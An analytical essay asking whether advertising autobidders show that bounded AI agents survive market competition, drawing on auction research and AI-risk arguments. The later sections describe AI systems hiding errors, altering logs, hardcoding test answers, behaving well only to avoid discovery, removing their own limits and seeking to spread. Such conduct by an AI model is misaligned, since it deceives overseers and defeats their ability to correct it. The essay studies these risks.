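# What Advertising Autobidders Do and Do Not Show About Bounded AI Agents in Competitive Markets

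## How autobidders work, and the argument drawn from them

An autobidder is software that bids for advertising space on an advertiser's behalf. The advertiser states a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible, and sets limits, such as a daily budget or an average cost per sale. Each time a suitable ad space comes up for auction, the software decides how much to bid. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes autobidding as the prevalent way to manage advertising campaigns. In *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022) cite a figure of more than 80% for its share of online advertising traffic.

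Autobidders compete with one another all day under limits, and advertisers keep using them. This makes them look like a counterexample to a view about AI risk. Some people who think about that risk expect competition to favour agents that pursue their goals without limit over agents with a *bounded objective*, meaning an aim with a limit built in. How much autobidders show about *general AI agents* (AI systems, today usually built on language models, that can take many kinds of action across many tasks) depends on what autobidders actually do.

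### How an ad auction works

Google's *The ad auction* describes what happens when someone searches for "pizza delivery". Google's system first collects the ads whose keywords match the search closely enough and drops those that cannot run, for instance because they target another country. It then removes ads that fall short of a minimum quality. It ranks the rest by Ad Rank, a score that combines the advertiser's bid with the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the context of the search and a few other factors. The process runs again for the next search and may show different ads.

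Google defines a bid as the most that an advertiser will pay for a click, and the actual price is often lower. In the simplest textbook auction of this kind, the *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. A buyer who knows what the ad space is worth then has no reason to bid anything other than that value. Bidding less risks losing a good purchase, bidding more risks winning at a loss, and neither changes the price of spaces that the buyer would have won anyway. Economists call an auction with this property *truthful*. *First-price auctions*, in which the winner pays the full bid, are not truthful, and Deng and colleagues note that Google's ad exchange moved to that format in September 2019.

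*Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes a market in which thousands of advertisers compete at the same time for a limited supply of ad spaces. Under second-price rules, the highest losing bid sets the price the winner pays. An advertiser that starts to bid more aggressively therefore makes it harder for others to win, and can raise the price they pay even in auctions it loses.

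### What the advertiser sets and what the software decides

Before autobidding, an advertiser entered a separate bid for each keyword or group of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, describes the products that replaced this system. In the oldest, the advertiser supplies keywords and a daily budget, and the software bids to get as many clicks as possible within that budget. A later product, *Target CPA* (cost per acquisition), adds a limit on the average cost of a conversion, such as a sale or sign-up.

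In an example from Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, an advertiser enters a target of $10, and the software tries to get as many conversions as possible within the budget at an average of $10 each. Any single conversion may cost more or less. *Target ROAS* (return on ad spend) does the same for advertisers whose sales differ in value. In Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, a shoe shop wants $5 of sales for each $1 of advertising, so it enters 500%. Advertisers can also leave the target out, and the software then tries to spend the whole budget to get as many conversions, or as much sales value, as it can.

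The software decides the rest, which is only one number per auction, the bid. It chooses the bid by predicting how likely the person searching is to buy. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists signals that include the person's device, city, local time and language, any earlier visits to the shop's site, and the exact words of the search. A shoe shop's bidder may bid more for "leather boots" than for "boot repairs", even though both searches match the keyword "boots".

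### The bidder's problem in symbols

Suppose that a bidder faces a series of auctions, numbered j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let vⱼ be the value of winning auction j, for example the predicted number of sales, which will usually be a small fraction such as 0.02. Let xⱼ be 1 if the bidder wins that auction and 0 if it loses, and let pⱼ be what it pays. The advertiser has set a budget B and a target cost per sale T. The bidder chooses its bids so as to

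> maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ
>
> subject to Σ pⱼ ≤ B
>
> and Σ pⱼ ≤ T · Σ xⱼvⱼ

An autobidder tries to win as much value as possible while keeping total payments within the budget and the average cost per sale within the target. Both limits apply to the whole series of auctions, so the bidder can overpay in one auction and make up for it in another. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a bidding system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, starts from the same problem.

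Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, worked out how to bid in this situation when the auction is truthful. The (very nearly) optimal bid in auction j is

> vⱼ × (1 + γT) / (β + γ)

Here β is the number of extra sales that one more dollar of budget would bring, and γ is the number that one more dollar of leeway under the cost target would bring. Each is zero when its limit has room to spare. The fraction is the same in every auction, so the autobidder only has to find a single multiplier and apply it to each prediction.

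Nobody knows β and γ in advance, because they depend on future searches and rivals' bids. The software estimates them from past data and corrects them as it goes. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes a simple method for a bidder with a budget, which spreads the budget evenly over the expected auctions. If an auction costs more than its share, the software bids a little lower in the next one, and if it costs less, a little higher. The software stops bidding when it has spent the budget.

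If all advertisers use such software, each bidder's corrections change the prices the others face. Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under some technical assumptions, there is a stable point at which every bidder does as well as it can within its own limits. Limited bidders can therefore coexist in theory, but this does not show how they would fare against bidders without limits.

### Value maximisers and profit maximisers

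A bidder that solves the problem above is a *value maximiser*. It seeks as much value as its limits allow, regardless of how much profit is left. Traditional auction theory assumed a *profit maximiser* (called a utility maximiser in auction papers), which maximises value minus payment, Σ (xⱼvⱼ − pⱼ), with value measured in money. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) points out that traditional auction rules may perform badly when the bidders are value maximisers.

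The difference between maximising profit and maximising value also matters here because only its limits restrain a value maximiser's spending. A profit maximiser with no budget limit still stops buying when a sale would cost more than it is worth. A value maximiser with no limits would buy every useful ad space at any price.

A firm that wants profit might use a value maximiser for several reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues mention in their survey that advertisers often find it hard to put a money value on a click or a sale. They also report an informal explanation that managers have slightly different interests from the department that buys the ads, so they give it a simple goal with clear constraints. A more theoretical explanation concerns trust in the platform. If the platform can change the auction's rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising the minimum price, a profit-seeking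 advertiser may do better with a bidder that works to a target.

Actual products also depart from the textbook problem. When the budget limits a campaign, the solution above buys the cheapest sales first, and the average cost stays below the target. Since August 17, 2026, according to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, a budget-limited campaign with a $10 target and an actual average cost of $5 sees that cost rise toward $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

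### Three kinds of limit

A "bounded objective" can mean one with a limit on spending, on the result sought, or on the tasks and means allowed.

A budget is the simplest limit on spending. Google's *About spending limits* promises that an advertiser with an average daily budget of $10 will, in most campaigns, never pay more than $20 in one day or $304 in one month. If the clicks on a busy day come to $23, Google bills $20 and absorbs the other $3. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* confirms that the August change to bidding left these caps in place. A cost target is looser, because Google promises only to try to keep the average cost at the target. More importantly, the target limits the average cost but not total spending. Aggarwal and colleagues observed in 2019 that the ceiling on spending then depends on what the bidder wins. The more sales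 the software finds at an acceptable average cost, the more it may spend.

A limit on the result sought defines how much is enough. An agent that seeks a good enough result and has no preference for more is a *satisficer*. Few autobidders are satisficers. Target CPA, for example, sets no number of sales at which the software stops seeking more. Target impression share bidding, which is for advertisers who want their ads to be seen, comes closest to being an exception. In the example from Google's *About Target impression share bidding*, the advertiser asks for the first position on the page in 65% of the auctions where the ad could appear, and the software sets its bids to reach that share. It has no reason to seek 80%. But the advertiser can also enter 100%, in which case the target no longer limits the share the software seeks.

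An autobidder's tasks and means are limited to submitting bids. It cannot borrow money, launch a product or talk a competitor into leaving the market. The platform's interface imposes this limit, so nobody needs to write it into the objective. That makes the limit easy to overlook, but it may restrict the autobidder more than the budget does.

An autobidder therefore has limits on what it spends and what it can do, but rarely on how much it tries to achieve. Target CPA, for instance, is a poor example of an AI agent that settles for "enough".

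### The argument in steps

The auction researchers named above write about bids, prices and efficiency. The argument below extends their work to AI agents in general, a use they do not discuss. It has three premises and two conclusions, and each depends on a question that the basic mechanics leave open.

1. *Autobidders have bounded objectives.* They have limits, certainly. The doubt is whether a value maximiser with a cost target is modest in any sense that matters, given that it always seeks more sales.
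2. *Autobidders face strong competition.* They compete hard for ad space. But a bidder that loses an auction loses one ad space and carries on. Whether bidders also compete for their own continued use depends on who owns them and who sets their limits, and the platform that runs the auction often supplies the bidders too.
3. *Autobidders persist, with their limits intact.* This depends on how reliably the software keeps to its limits, and on what happens when it fails to.
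4. *So bounded objectives can survive competition.* This follows only if competition had a real chance to wear the limits away. An advertiser decides each day's budget. An agent that could keep what it earned, and bid with it the next day, would be in a different kind of contest.
5. *So bounded general AI agents could survive competition too.* This depends on how far the result is owed to the small number of things that a bidder can do, and on which other features of the ad market would carry over to general agents.

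The wording of steps 4 and 5 is deliberately weak. Autobidders might be a sound counterexample to the claim that competition always eliminates bounded objectives, and one such counterexample is enough to refute it. But ad auctions are only one case from one industry, so step 5 needs a good deal of support from elsewhere if the claim is that competition usually eliminates bounded objectives, or does so when agents are capable enough.

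### What it is that survives

In this argument, "survive" can refer to a particular agent, a type of objective, or the firm that uses the agent, and in advertising these have very different lifespans.

An autobidding system can switch between bidding models many times a day while the problem it solves stays the same. The system that Wu and colleagues built at Kuaishou is meant to get as much value as possible within a budget and a cost target. It keeps a pool of bidding models, including a simple feedback controller, a planner and several models trained on past data, and every two minutes a selection program chooses which of them will bid. Once an hour a language model adjusts, within fixed bounds, the settings they all work under, such as the lowest and highest permitted bid.

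The type of objective has lasted much longer. Target CPA was already an established product when Aggarwal and colleagues wrote about it in 2019, and Google still offers it in 2026, though its label and its behaviour under tight budgets have changed. The argument depends on the type of objective lasting, because step 3 would still be true if advertisers replaced every model each night and gave the new ones the same bounded objective.

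A shoe shop can go bankrupt even if its bidder performs perfectly, and Target CPA will continue without the shop. But firms do put some pressure on bidders. Wu and colleagues warn that software that learns by unrestricted trial and error can use up a budget or break a cost target within minutes, and that advertisers leave as a result. A bidder that ignores its limits can therefore lose customers in this market, whereas the pessimistic view of competition implies the opposite.

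But the advertiser who leaves is usually a business seeking profit, and its own aims have no comparable limit. It will raise the budget whenever a higher budget would increase its profit. A sceptic could accept that bounded bidders survive and still argue that they survive as tools of firms that always want more.

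## The case that bounded objectives survive competition

A firm that always wants more profit still has to choose its tools. If such firms keep choosing bidders with limits, a market of ambitious firms can also be a market of bounded agents. This is the strongest version of the favourable reading of the ad market. It requires evidence that advertisers do choose limits, and a reason they would keep doing so.

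### How much advertising runs under limits

Deng and colleagues cite weak evidence for their figure that autobidding accounts for more than 80% of online ad traffic. Their source, a 2020 eMarketer trade article titled *US Programmatic Digital Display Ad Spending Will Grow Despite Pandemic-Related Recession*, forecast that "programmatic" buying would make up 84.5% of US spending on digital display ads that year. Programmatic buying means buying ad space through automated systems, and it includes deals that a buyer and a seller arrange directly. The forecast covers one type of ad in one country, and it doesn't measure traffic or autobidding.

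Google reports a similar figure on its undated page *Optimise your bids and budgets*, where it says that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. But this figure counts every advertiser equally, regardless of how much it spends, and automated bidding includes strategies with no cost target.

More recent figures are available for revenue. Meta's Advantage+, a suite that automates the choice of audience, placement and budget, was earning at a rate of $75 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026). Meta's total ad revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, so the suite brought in a little under a third of it. Neither figure separates ads bought under a cost target from other ads. Nobody appears to have published the share of 2025 or 2026 ad spending that was under cost or return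 targets.

The remaining evidence is partial. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) states that autobidders with a required return, including Target CPA and Target ROAS, dominate the market in many regions of the world, but it gives no source. *OneBid* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Kuaishou, calls bidding to a target cost per result the prevailing form of advertising, also without giving a number.

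The best recent count comes from Adalysis, a company that sells software for managing Google ads. Its *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025) covers 16,825 search campaigns over three months. Among ordinary campaigns that produced sales or sign-ups, the most common strategy was Maximize conversions, which has a budget but no cost target. Target CPA came second. But 80% of "brand" campaigns, which show ads to people who search for the advertiser's own name, used Target CPA or Target ROAS. Target CPA alone accounted for more than half of the campaigns with over 1,000 conversions a month. Adalysis counted campaigns rather than spending, but the share of money under targets is probably higher than the share of campaigns, because large campaigns use targets more often.

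An earlier study of 14,584 accounts, Hopkins's *The Impact of Bidding Strategies on Google Ads Performance*, found more mixed results. Most advertisers who maximised the number of conversions set no target, while most who maximised the value of conversions did.

However, an autobidder with no cost or return target can still be limited by a budget. Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* describes the choice as between a fixed budget and a fixed cost or return. Li and colleagues report that advertisers at Kuaishou tend to set weak budgets or none, because the platform compensates them if spending exceeds what the cost target allows. In both places advertisers choose which limit to rely on, which is good evidence that bounded objectives are normal in the industry. It is much weaker evidence that they outperform unbounded ones, because few unbounded bidders seem to be available.

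### Why a buyer would want a limited bidder

The simplest reason is predictable cost. Suppose a shop makes $15 on each pair of shoes before paying for advertising. With a target of $10 per sale, it expects to keep about $5 a pair, and it can plan its prices and stock around that. Adalysis found some sign of this motive in the same data. *When should you switch from Max to Target bidding?* (2025) reports that many advertisers change strategy as their budgets grow in order to get consistent returns. Above about 30 conversions a month, a campaign is more likely to use Target CPA than Maximize conversions. This pattern would also fit another explanation, that small campaigns often lack the data a target needs to work well.

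A limit also makes the software easier to check. Li and Tang point out that only the platform has the data and computing power to bid optimally. An advertiser can't tell whether 23 cents was the right bid for a particular click, but it can divide the month's spending by the month's sales and see whether the result is close to $10, provided the sales figure is right. To check that the software had maximized profit, the advertiser would need to know what every bid it did not make would have brought in.

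A budget also limits the damage from a wrong forecast. In the experiments in *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), as in real auctions, the bidder has only a prediction of the chance of a sale when it bids. Say the software predicts two sales per 100 clicks and pays 20 cents a click, expecting each sale to cost $10. If only one click in 100 leads to a sale, each sale costs $20. A bidder with no limits could repeat the mistake on every click it could find, but a budget of $100 stops the loss at $100 however bad the forecast is. A cost target protects more slowly because the software has to detect the shortfall in sales before it lowers its bids, and Li and colleagues note that sales data is often sparse and late.

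Kuaishou goes further and in effect sells the limit with a guarantee, since the platform bears the cost of overspending. It therefore has reason to train its bidder not to overspend. The training score rises with each dollar spent up to the total the cost target allows, then falls by the same amount with each dollar beyond it. If the target allows $100, spending $110 earns the same score as spending $90.

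Some developers also compare bidding software partly on how well it keeps to its limits. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark, records the share of advertisers whose cost per sale went over target, and its overall score penalises software that wins extra sales by exceeding the target. The stated reason is that breaches erode advertisers' trust. A developer who chooses software by this score will tend to discard the less restrained options, so selection at that stage favours limits.

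The main evidence against this story comes from Hopkins, who found that setting a target was more likely to hurt an account than help it. Advertisers who maximised conversions without a target got a lower cost per sale and a higher return than those who set one. But Hopkins compared different advertisers, rather than the same advertisers with and without a target, and suspects that some of them chose bad targets. Jyll Saskin Gales, an advertising coach quoted in the study, drew a more favourable lesson from it, because campaigns using Target CPA had the lowest cost per sale of any strategy. If targets do reduce performance, advertisers who knowingly accept worse results in exchange for predictability may keep using them indefinitely, while those who don't realise the targets are hurting them may learn better or lose business to rivals.

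### Whether a limit loses auctions

A limit could appeal to buyers and still be a handicap in the auction. Auction theory is partly reassuring on this point. Deng and colleagues studied first-price auctions in which value maximisers with a required return compete against profit maximisers with no limits, a contest similar to the one between bounded and unbounded AI agents.

If two shops each gain $10 from a sale and expect an ad space to bring 0.02 sales, the space is worth 20 cents to both. The first shop uses a profit maximiser, which has to bid less than 20 cents to make a profit. The second uses a more limited bidder, a value maximiser with a target cost of $10 per sale. It can win by bidding the full 20 cents every time, and if its predictions are right, its average cost will never exceed the target.

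Deng and colleagues' proofs use the same fact, that a bidder with a required return can always bid what an ad space is worth to it without breaking its limit. From this and a separate analysis of the profit maximisers, they show that when both kinds of bidder are present, the total value they obtain at any stable point is at least about 46% of the best possible total. (They adjust each bidder's value for its required return.)

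The guarantee applies to the total, not to any particular bidder's share. The model also leaves out budgets, although a bidder whose budget has run out wins nothing. Most importantly, the result depends on how tight the limit is. If the second shop wants some profit and sets its target at $6, the same simple strategy gives a bid of 12 cents, and the rival with no limit can outbid it while still making money. So only loose limits avoid handicapping a bidder in the auction.

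### Barak and Edelman on short-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a broader argument that supports the same conclusion. They argue that AI systems could take control away from humans only if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals and if, in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals were powerful. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the second, which they call Hypothesis 2. If Hypothesis 2 holds, a company or country that restricts itself to AI with short-term goals will fall badly behind its competitors.

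Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a design for a bridge or a program that must pass certain tests. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's market value over ten years, needs planning that spans long periods and many people. They argue that the relevant contest is between humans equipped with short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

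Barak and Edelman's main reason is that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one for the next few days, but further ahead its errors grow until it does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, where many unpredictable people interact. They also cite data from Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees had cognitive scores about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors were about 1.2 above. If processing information quickly were the key to running a large company, they argue, the people who run them would have scores in the top 0.1%.

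The Swedish data is not strong evidence. Boards choose chief executives for other qualities as well, which lowers their average score even if intelligence helps at every level. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are a poor guide to how a system far outside it would perform.

Another part of the argument concerns training. Suppose that an AI system learns by trial and error and receives a reward only after H steps, and that each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

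> (1 − p)ᴴ

With p at 5%, this is about 60% for 10 steps and 0.6% for 100. Long tasks therefore give the system very little to learn from, and Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives instead. They add that a system trained this way will not reliably develop a long-term goal unless that goal is correlated with doing well on the short tasks. This is the most dated part of the essay, since developers now train language models by trial and error on much longer tasks. But a program that takes a day to write and then passes or fails its tests is still a short-term product in their sense. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with them about Hypothesis 2 in particular.

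Barak and Edelman expect AI to be especially useful for optimising an objective under constraints after someone else has set the strategy. They do not discuss ad auctions, but an autobidder fits this description well. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues treat bidding as a task that lasts for a fixed period, such as a day, and they can score the result against the cost target. People decide what to sell and what a sale is worth.

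Their argument does not fit perfectly, because a short-term AI may still pursue its task as hard as it can. It supports limits on tasks and on how far ahead an agent plans, but it gives no particular reason to think that agents that stop at "enough" will do well.

### Drexler on AI as services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reached a related conclusion by a different route in 2019. His *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. AI research also consists of such jobs. Developers can automate them bit by bit, including building new services, until the collection can do almost anything a customer might want. The collection as a whole then has general ability, and no single system needs lasting goals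 of its own.

Unlike Barak and Edelman's argument, Drexler's does not depend on AI being weak at long-range planning. It rests on what people want from AI. A customer who orders a translation gains nothing if the system that produces it also pursues long-term goals. Drexler did not deny that someone could build a general agent with such goals, but he argued that people could have very capable AI without one.

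One objection is that customers may also want to automate the coordination between services, and a single agent might do that better than a chain of separate tools. Advantage+ is a small example from advertising, because it combines several choices in one automated process. Its annual revenue rate grew by about a quarter in nine months, from the $60 billion that PPC Land, a trade news site, reports for the third quarter of 2025. But the combined product still does a bounded job, which is to place ads.

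Neither Drexler's argument nor Barak and Edelman's depends on autobidders, so problems with the ad case would not undermine either one. If autobidders are a fair test, their success adds some support to both.

### What one surviving case can prove

Google's Target CPA can serve as a counterexample to the claim that competition always eliminates bounded objectives. According to Adalysis, Google launched it in 2007 as Conversion Optimizer, at first only for campaigns with at least 300 conversions a month. Nineteen years later, it is still in wide use.

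The autobidder evidence doesn't help estimate how often bounded agents survive competition. That estimate would require a list of markets where bounded agents faced competition, including those where they disappeared. Autobidders attract attention in this debate because they survived. The 16,825 campaigns are also not separate tests, since they all ran on one company's system and used the same menu of strategies.

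The example also leaves open when limits survive competition. They may last in ad auctions because buyers value predictable costs and results they can check. If so, buyers of general AI agents should want limits too, at least where they bear the consequences of mistakes and can tell whether the agent stayed within its limits. Or limits may last mainly because the platforms decide which options buyers get and have their own reasons for offering limits. In that case, the survival of limits elsewhere would depend on whether someone had similar control over the market and wanted to use it the same way.

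## The case that competition wears limits away

A sceptic can accept that Target CPA has lasted nineteen years and still expect limits on AI agents to disappear. An agent might remove its own limit, training might favour agents with longer-term aims than anybody intended, or a market might reward firms whose agents have fewer limits. A reply to one of these arguments often doesn't answer the others.

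### An agent that removes its own limit

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that an agent which settles for "enough" may not keep doing so. His satisficer only needs its expected score, such as the number of paperclips it makes, to reach a set level. If that level is nine, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips.

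Such an agent could reach the level by working out a plan and following it. It could also turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser do the planning. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes does not, so

> E(U, if a maximiser of U acts) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U acts)

where E stands for the expected value. If the task is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to get enough.

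A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected prize would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Another reader pointed out that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9. It would not need to rewrite itself, but it would already be acting like a maximiser.

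Most of the other objections concern the definition of a satisficer. Armstrong put a limit on the *expected* score but not on the score itself. His agent would therefore be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If the score itself is limited, so that paperclips beyond the ninth don't count, the gamble is almost worthless and the agent gains nothing by removing the limit. Armstrong replied that this second agent is already a maximiser of a bounded score, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

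The difference matters to anyone designing an agent, because only Armstrong's version has a reason to drop its limit. The second version has a different problem, which Armstrong also mentioned. It can always become a little more certain that it has nine paperclips, for instance by recounting them. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), Jemal Young lists more ordinary causes of unlimited goals, such as training on open-ended tasks. Young adds in the discussion that nobody has yet observed an AI becoming a maximiser in order to reduce its uncertainty, and that models trained to be helpful stop without trouble.

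### Training that favours longer aims

Barak and Edelman doubted that training on short tasks would produce long-term goals. In his reply, Paul Christiano agrees that AI will probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions. He also thinks developers could postpone the most dangerous problems significantly, though not indefinitely, by deliberately keeping to narrow systems and using the fact that checking work is often easier than doing it.

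He objects that Barak and Edelman considered only one reason for long-term goals to appear, namely that developers want AI that plans far ahead. He thinks such goals could also arise by accident, while developers are correcting short-term misbehaviour.

Suppose an AI writes code for a business, and the owner can judge the code either by reading it or by running it for an hour and watching the results. Running it usually reveals more, so owners under competitive pressure will tend to judge by results. But an AI rewarded for the first hour's results learns whatever makes that hour look good, which may include hiding errors, altering logs or faking user reports. Some weeks later the owner discovers the tampering, labels it as bad behaviour and trains the AI on those examples. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will later discover. In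 the second case, its goals have begun to extend to events weeks ahead.

The same thing could happen without any retraining. Christiano imagines that 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The 95% tamper whenever it helps them at the time, while the 5% behave well because discovery would spoil their plans. Suppose a developer starts with 100 such systems and, in each round of checks, catches and discards half of the remaining tamperers. After five rounds, about 3 of the 95 tamperers are left along with all 5 long-term systems, so removing most of the bad behaviour has left the developer with mostly long-term agents.

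Christiano also describes how long-term goals could arise without tampering. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training, because training would change that goal if it did poorly. Many long-term goals therefore produce good training results, whereas few short-term goals do, chiefly the goal of scoring well. This argument is more speculative than the one about tampering. Training also discourages long-term goals, since it penalises an AI that gives up reward now for something later. Christiano put the chance that this becomes a serious problem, soon enough to matter and hard to fix, at about 25%. He put the chance of significant trouble from tampering at 40%, which he called a wild guess, assuming that developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

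The short-term misbehaviour has since become common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test data and play down problems in order to score well. This supports the first half of Christiano's story but does not show that correcting the behaviour produces long-term goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as strengthening whatever "motivations" lead to rewarded actions, but a motivation in this sense can be as modest as wanting the brackets in a program to match.

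One reader objected that a dishonest AI harms a business much as a dishonest employee would, so the business has good reason to fix the problem properly. Christiano answered that firms would probably adopt a proper fix if it were fairly easy. If it were not, they would be tempted to train away the visible symptoms, telling themselves that a rival would do it anyway. His argument about training therefore depends partly on how much pressure firms are under.

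### Markets that reward fewer limits

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that markets would favour "agent AIs", which act for themselves, over "tool AIs", which only supply information for people to act on. He argued that agents are faster and cheaper because nobody has to approve each step, and that they learn better because they can choose what data to collect and which experiments to run. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong had suggested that a tool AI asked for the best plan with the resources available might recommend using itself as an agent, since it is one of those resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that users want AI agents and that selling them makes business sense.

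Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents would specialise. He noted that in a chatbot like GPT-3.5, nearly all the computing went into a large static model that predicts text, and a small amount of further training made it useful. His argument is much weaker now, because developers put far more of their computing into training models to act than they did then.

Advertising also supports Gwern's argument, at least on speed, because no advertiser could approve a separate bid for every search. But the software that places those bids still has a budget. Gwern's argument explains why a market would prefer AI that acts without asking, and such AI can still have strict limits on what it may spend or do. Barak and Edelman likewise did not object to AI that takes actions, as long as its goals were short-term.

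In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues more directly that competition wears limits away. He imagines companies giving AI agents a goal along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus a few things that are occasionally very profitable, so it will generally do better. Other companies then copy it.

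Hendrycks also expects companies to widen the agents' tasks. In one of his examples, an AI spends a year producing targeted ads from detailed instructions, and the company then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign based on past successes. As requests become vaguer, companies may also give their AIs bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire.

This argument rests on natural selection, which needs only three conditions, known as the Lewontin conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. AI agents can easily meet all three. In the extreme case, Hendrycks predicts "fitness convergence", in which agents that can edit their own values end up valuing their own spread above everything else, because any other value would put them at a disadvantage.

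But these conditions only establish that selection takes place, not what it favours. Autobidders also meet them, because platforms offer several bidding strategies and build new versions on old ones, and advertisers adopt some more than others. Yet Wu and colleagues warned that advertisers leave when a bidder breaks its limits, so selection in that market can favour restraint. Hendrycks himself puts usefulness to the user first in his list of traits likely to spread, and notes that seeking power sometimes makes an agent less successful. The argument about side-constraints has a similar gap. An extra option helps an agent only if knowing about it doesn't change how others treat the agent, and a business partner may refuse to deal with an agent willing to cheat.

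In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked which part of the worry would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive, but doesn't think this alone means human values will lose out. Parents can hire a security guard without being good at guarding themselves, and people could likewise rely on very capable AI to serve their values. The harder question is whether some values are themselves a competitive disadvantage.

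Good values often don't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. An agent that wants to create happy lives and an agent that wants to make paperclips both need resources first. They can gather resources by the same methods and differ only in how they use them. The strategy-stealing assumption, named after an essay by Christiano, is that agents with good values can always copy their rivals in this way. If the two agents waste resources by racing each other, both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

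Carlsmith's main example of how the assumption could fail is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else wouldn't do that, and the locust has no reason to agree to stop. More familiar behavior could also handicap an agent, such as refusing to lie, taking time to reflect, protecting fragile humans, or making sure its successors keep the same values.

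The usual remedy is to restrain competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by capping growth and military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much of this, although he fears it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. One commenter thought he was too pessimistic about unrestrained competition. The commenter put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose only around 20% of the future's value on average.

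### How much a limit costs

The main reply to all these market arguments is that selection against a limit is only as strong as the cost of keeping it. Suppose that in each round of competition, agents with a limit grow by a fraction c less than agents without one. After n rounds, the ratio of limited to unlimited agents has been multiplied by

> (1 − c)ⁿ

If the limit puts agents at a disadvantage of c = 1% per round, the ratio falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 rounds. If c is 0.01%, it falls only to 99%. If customers prefer limited agents, c is negative and the limited agents spread.

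Christiano thinks that keeping human values costs very little. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% while one group reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimates that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, which would still leave the group far richer than it started. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Growth of that size takes about 13 doublings, and if the group has 4% less to reinvest each time, it keeps 0.96¹³, or about 59%, of its original share.

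He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compared two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants only to expand and one that eventually wants to create happy lives. The second can expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once there is little left to claim. Its probes only have to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. The part of the universe that anyone can reach is also finite, so even a small handicap can compound for only a limited time.

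This reply works better for human values than for bounded objectives. It applies to agents that are willing to expand as hard as their rivals and act on their values afterwards. A satisficer that stops at "enough" and an agent with a fixed budget do not expand that way. In the savings example, a group that reinvested only half would end up with about 1/7,000 of its original share. A rule against lying might barely slow an agent's growth, but a ceiling on growth could leave it with almost no share.

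Christiano made the savings argument in a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch had described a "production web" in which company boards hand decisions to AI chief executives and then meet with them less often because meetings slow the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and their production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

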